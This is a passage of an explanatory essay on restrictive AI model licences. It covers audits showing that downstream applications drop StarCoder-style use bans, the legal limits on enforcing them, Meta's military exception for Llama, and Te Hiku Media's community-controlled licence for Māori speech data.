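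Some developers have dropped their use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached restrictions to its V3 model but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI removed use restrictions from the Dolma dataset so that it could release the models it had trained on Dolma as open source. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about the clauses, which vary and which courts had not tested.

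The same researchers also ran an online tool for writing RAILs, which people used to create 308 licences in 14 months. Every licence it produces includes ten compulsory clauses. One forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights unless the user tells that person about the effect and provides a way to appeal. The equivalent clause in StarCoder's licence requires only a notice that a machine was responsible. A tenant rejected by software would be much better off under the tool's clause, if the landlord obeyed it.

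### Two audits of the terms that reach applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tested whether the bans reach the people who use finished software. They collected licence information for 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for 9,112 of the models that had more than 20 "likes". They counted a project only if its code loaded a model, not if it just mentioned one in a comment. They found 136,375 projects, which between them used 6,999 of the models.

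For each link between a model and a project, the researchers compared the two licences. They grouped RAILs and similar licences, such as the one for Meta's Llama models, into a single machine-learning category. Only 0.4% of projects built on models in this category kept its terms. Across all licences, the model's terms conflicted with the project's in 35.5% of links. In most of those conflicts, the model's licence banned some uses while the project's permissive licence allowed almost anything.

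In July 2026 the same team published a second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Machine-learning licence terms were carried over from model to application in 4.2% of cases. Of the 321 downstream applications of StarCoder with a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's terms.

| | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
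|---|---|---|
| Models | 6,999, all with more than 20 likes | 5,556, all with declared training data |
| Applications | 136,375 | 24,076 |
| Unit of analysis | A link between one model and one application | A chain of one dataset, one model and one application |
| Machine-learning terms kept by applications | 0.4% | 4.2% |

The second audit's sample and counting method may have raised its figure, so the higher figure does not mean that developers became ten times more careful in a year. The audit covered only models whose publishers say what data they were trained on, which is about 7% of models on Hugging Face. It also appears to have left out GitHub projects that no other user had starred. Its method resembles that of *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a related study that excluded unstarred projects as toys. Better-known projects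 may well handle licences more carefully. The audit also counts an application once for every dataset behind its model, so if a model has 20 training datasets, one application that keeps its terms can add 20 successes to the total.

Both audits compared licence labels and did not look for banned uses. The 314 StarCoder applications may all be harmless code-completion programs. A missing label also does not always prove that someone broke the duty to pass on the bans. StarCoder's licence imposes that duty on people who share the model, but a GitHub project may contain only a few lines of code that fetch the model from Hugging Face. Anyone who runs the project would then have to accept the original licence there.

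Developers also neglect licences that ban nothing. The study of permissive licences found that many models lacked the required paperwork. Even when a model had it, only 5.75% of applications kept the copyright notice, one of the few things such a licence requires. StarCoder's bans therefore probably disappear because programmers pay little attention to licences, not because they want to write malware.

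The loss still matters because a small firm could copy one of the 314 applications and adapt it to screen job applicants. If the copy includes the model, the firm will find no warning in the project that the model's licence forbids discrimination. Some of this would be easy to correct, since the 2025 audit found that developers could resolve 86.4% of conflicts at the application stage by choosing a different licence. In 2026 the researchers urged Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licences of a project's components and warn when they clash. Honest developers would then learn about the bans, but BigCode would still not know what anyone does with StarCoder.

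### Why licensors rarely enforce the bans

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives many examples of people repeatedly violating AI companies' terms. Licensors of open models have particular trouble responding to violations.

Licensors cannot see what users do. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking whether people obey licence clauses as "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a program on GitHub loads StarCoder, but not that an immigration office runs a private copy of the program to reject asylum claims. BigCode's licence reserves a right to restrict forbidden use remotely, but according to BigCode's guidance, the model has no mechanism for this. The right is therefore useful only when someone runs StarCoder as an online service and can revoke a customer's access.

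Copyright law may not help enforce the bans either. StarCoder's licence permits copying only on condition that users obey the bans, and a copyright claim would require such a condition. But McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that weights fall outside copyright's rules on derivative works because they are functional, not expressive. If courts apply similar reasoning to the copying of weights, BigCode will have to rely on contract law. The licence allows for this by including a statement that it is also a contract.

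Whether copyright protects a model's weights could determine whom its developer can sue when a copy loses its licence terms. Suppose a programmer uploads a copy of BigCode's StarCoder to another website without the licence, and a stranger downloads it to write malware. If copyright protects the weights, BigCode can sue the stranger for unauthorised copying. Otherwise, it can sue the programmer who removed the terms but may have no claim against the stranger, who never accepted the licence.

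Licensors also have little reason to go to court. BigCode charges nothing for StarCoder, so it would struggle to prove that a forbidden use caused it a financial loss. Contractor and colleagues recognised in 2020 that an independent developer could hardly take on a large corporation. They suggested that volunteers publish a list of violations and find lawyers to bring cases for free. Such a group could take complaints from affected people as well as developers, which no licence discussed here provides for. Five years later, McDuff and colleagues, including Contractor, were still calling for a way to report and escalate violations.

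### Are unenforced bans worth having?

Kate Downing, a lawyer who specialises in open-source software, argued in 2023 that AI licensing cannot balance "open" with "responsible". The first of the 14 bans in StarCoder's licence, for example, covers any use that breaks any applicable law, including local law. A shop that built its website with StarCoder and broke a minor rule on displaying prices would technically be in breach. Companies with cautious lawyers may spend time and money on this risk, while a criminal who wants ransomware will ignore the licence.

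Supporters reply that the wording can improve. McDuff and colleagues found that most licences draw on a list of about 25 clauses, often in similar language, and the engineering body IEEE has published a standard for these licences. With shared wording, a company would not have to interpret a new text for every model. But a clause such as StarCoder's ban on any unlawful use would still be just as sweeping.

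The lic ­ence designers' better argument is that the licences are a way for AI developers to regulate themselves and establish shared expectations, as they said in a discussion summarised in the Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* A ban can have this effect without a lawsuit. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Cooley, calls the licence the "threshold issue" for companies considering an open model. A software supplier that follows this advice may turn down a contract to automate asylum decisions, even if BigCode would never have found out. Nobody knows how often this happens, because projects that companies decide not to build don't appear on GitHub.

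Henderson and Lemley think that legislation should distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. They worry that private terms can discourage honest research and restrict competition, and advise policymakers not to rely on terms that courts have yet to test. Legislation is the better approach for serious harms. A statute against fully automated asylum decisions would cover every model, including the majority whose licences have no bans, and could give the applicant a right to challenge the result. A licence can still be useful while there is no statute, particularly for a flaw that only the developer knows about, such as a weather model's poor forecasts outside one region.

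### Meta's military exception

A licensor can also relax its own restrictions. Meta's policy for Llama barred military and warfare uses, but in November 2024 Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta did not need anyone's agreement to make this exception, and people who might be targeted by a military system built on Llama had no more say in it than in the original ban.

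Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with links to the country's military, had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Reporters learned of this from the researchers' published papers. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take back a model already downloaded. The ban did not stop a military that ignored it, and Meta waived it when it wanted to supply its own government.

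The licensor of an open model can relax a limit more easily than tighten one. BigCode lets people use StarCoder perpetually as long as they obey the licence, so a new ban would bind only people who accepted it with a later version. Customers of online AI services have less protection against new rules. Newman and Sawicki (2026) warn in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that suppliers can change their terms unilaterally.

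### A licence written by the community

Te Hiku Media's licence comes from the people whose language the AI system uses. Tribes in the far north of New Zealand set up the organisation more than 30 years ago to revive the Māori language, which the government had suppressed for decades. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes the AI tools Te Hiku Media has developed since, including Rongo, an app that teaches pronunciation.

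Te Hiku built its models on recordings that speakers had agreed to contribute. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* says that the archive holds around 1,000 hours of speech from more than 30 years, and that contributors keep ownership of their material. Other developers can use the models without having a copy by sending recordings to Papa Reo, an online service that can, for example, transcribe Māori speech.

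Te Hiku calls its terms a Kaitiakitanga Licence. A *kaitiaki* is a guardian, and Te Hiku is meant to look after the tools and data for the community without owning them in the ordinary commercial sense. The licence's principles include building Māori capability and returning benefits to the community that the data came from (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*).

The licence for Papa Reo forbids several uses, according to Kukutai:

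- surveillance and tracking;
- building collections of Māori language data;
- mining Māori data;
- anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, which hold that Māori should control data about their people, language and culture.

Te Hiku Media wants more people to speak Māori, but without the second ban a technology company could send thousands of hours of Māori audio through Papa Reo, keep the transcripts and train a competing product on them. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains that many Māori lack the resources to benefit from tools open to everyone, so simply opening access could help wealthy outsiders more than the people who supplied the speech.

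### Who decides on access, and who controls the recordings

Before using Papa Reo, a developer must sign a legally binding agreement not to use it for banned purposes. Te Hiku grants access only if the developer's intentions fit with *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. A judge might find this test as hard to apply as the JSON licence's rule about good and evil. But Te Hiku can apply it before granting access, without having to prove anything to a court. A developer who wanted to use Papa Reo to monitor calls for the police would have to lie to get access.

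This gives Te Hiku three advantages over BigCode: it knows who its users are, has a signed contract with each of them, and can stop serving any who break the terms. Contractor and colleagues similarly noted in 2020 that cutting off an online service is quicker and cheaper than suing. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues advise anyone who needs users to obey a restrictive licence to back it with a contract or controlled access, because labels alone do not last.

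Te Hiku would still have trouble detecting some breaches. A developer could transcribe interviews through Papa Reo, save the text and later use it for surveillance. The recordings themselves might not look suspicious. No court is known to have ruled on the licence, so it is unclear what damages Te Hiku could recover or how a judge would interpret *tikanga*.

Control over recordings depends on which service people submit them to. If a tribal archive sends interviews with elders to Papa Reo, the archive remains the guardian of the recordings and decides whether the broadcaster Te Hiku Media may use them to improve the service. Te Hiku Media's published terms apply the same principle to Kaituhi, an app that relies on Papa Reo. With Rongo, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian. A learner who records herself practising a sentence allows Te Hiku Media to use the recording to train its pronunciation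 and speech recognition models. She has to trust it to represent her interests, although she may not belong to any of the tribes that founded it.

After Te Hiku built its speech recognition system, large technology companies tried to buy rights to it, according to Gazibara in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*. Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now its chief executive, said "they want to sell our language back to us as a service". Te Hiku could refuse regardless of the licence because it had the recordings and the models, and nobody could take them without its consent.

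Te Hiku has accepted other arrangements. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, announced that Te Hiku would train its tools on RNZ recordings to recognise more tribal dialects. RNZ and the national audiovisual archive, Ngā Taonga, set conditions for the project. In the announcement, Jones said the tools were 92% accurate in Māori and better than those of the large technology companies. Te Hiku has an interest in promoting its tools, but if the figure is right, strict terms have not stopped it from building good ones.

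### Speech that is already on the web

The licence cannot control Māori speech that companies get elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition model, on a huge collection of web audio that included Māori. It did not need Papa Reo, so it had no reason to sign Te Hiku's agreement. Te Hiku calls Whisper "another case study in Colonisation" in an article linked from its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. Hollywood's unions have the same difficulty with AI developers that never signed their agreements.

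Copyright might help the owner of a recording, but the owner could be a broadcaster or video producer rather than the speaker, and no one owns the language itself. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* adds that individual creators need considerable resources to track violations. New Zealand law gives Māori little else to rely on. Kukutai notes that the country has no statute on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

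Communities have also used Traditional Knowledge labels to assert control over material that outsiders already hold. These digital tags show where a recording came from and how the community wants people to treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a tribe in north-eastern North America, have applied them to recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels are not legally enforceable, so they help mainly with libraries and researchers who are willing to follow them. They could also be lost when someone copies the recordings into a training dataset, much as StarCoder's terms disappeared from 314 applications.

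Āhau, a Māori technology company, relies on how data is stored rather than on a licence. Families use its app to record their genealogy, which many Māori consider sacred. The app encrypts the information and keeps it on the family's own devices or on a computer run by their kinship group. Āhau has no central database for a developer to buy or copy. This protects private records better than a licence could, but it would not suit Te Hiku, a radio station that works to revive the Māori language by broadcasting it to as many people as possible.
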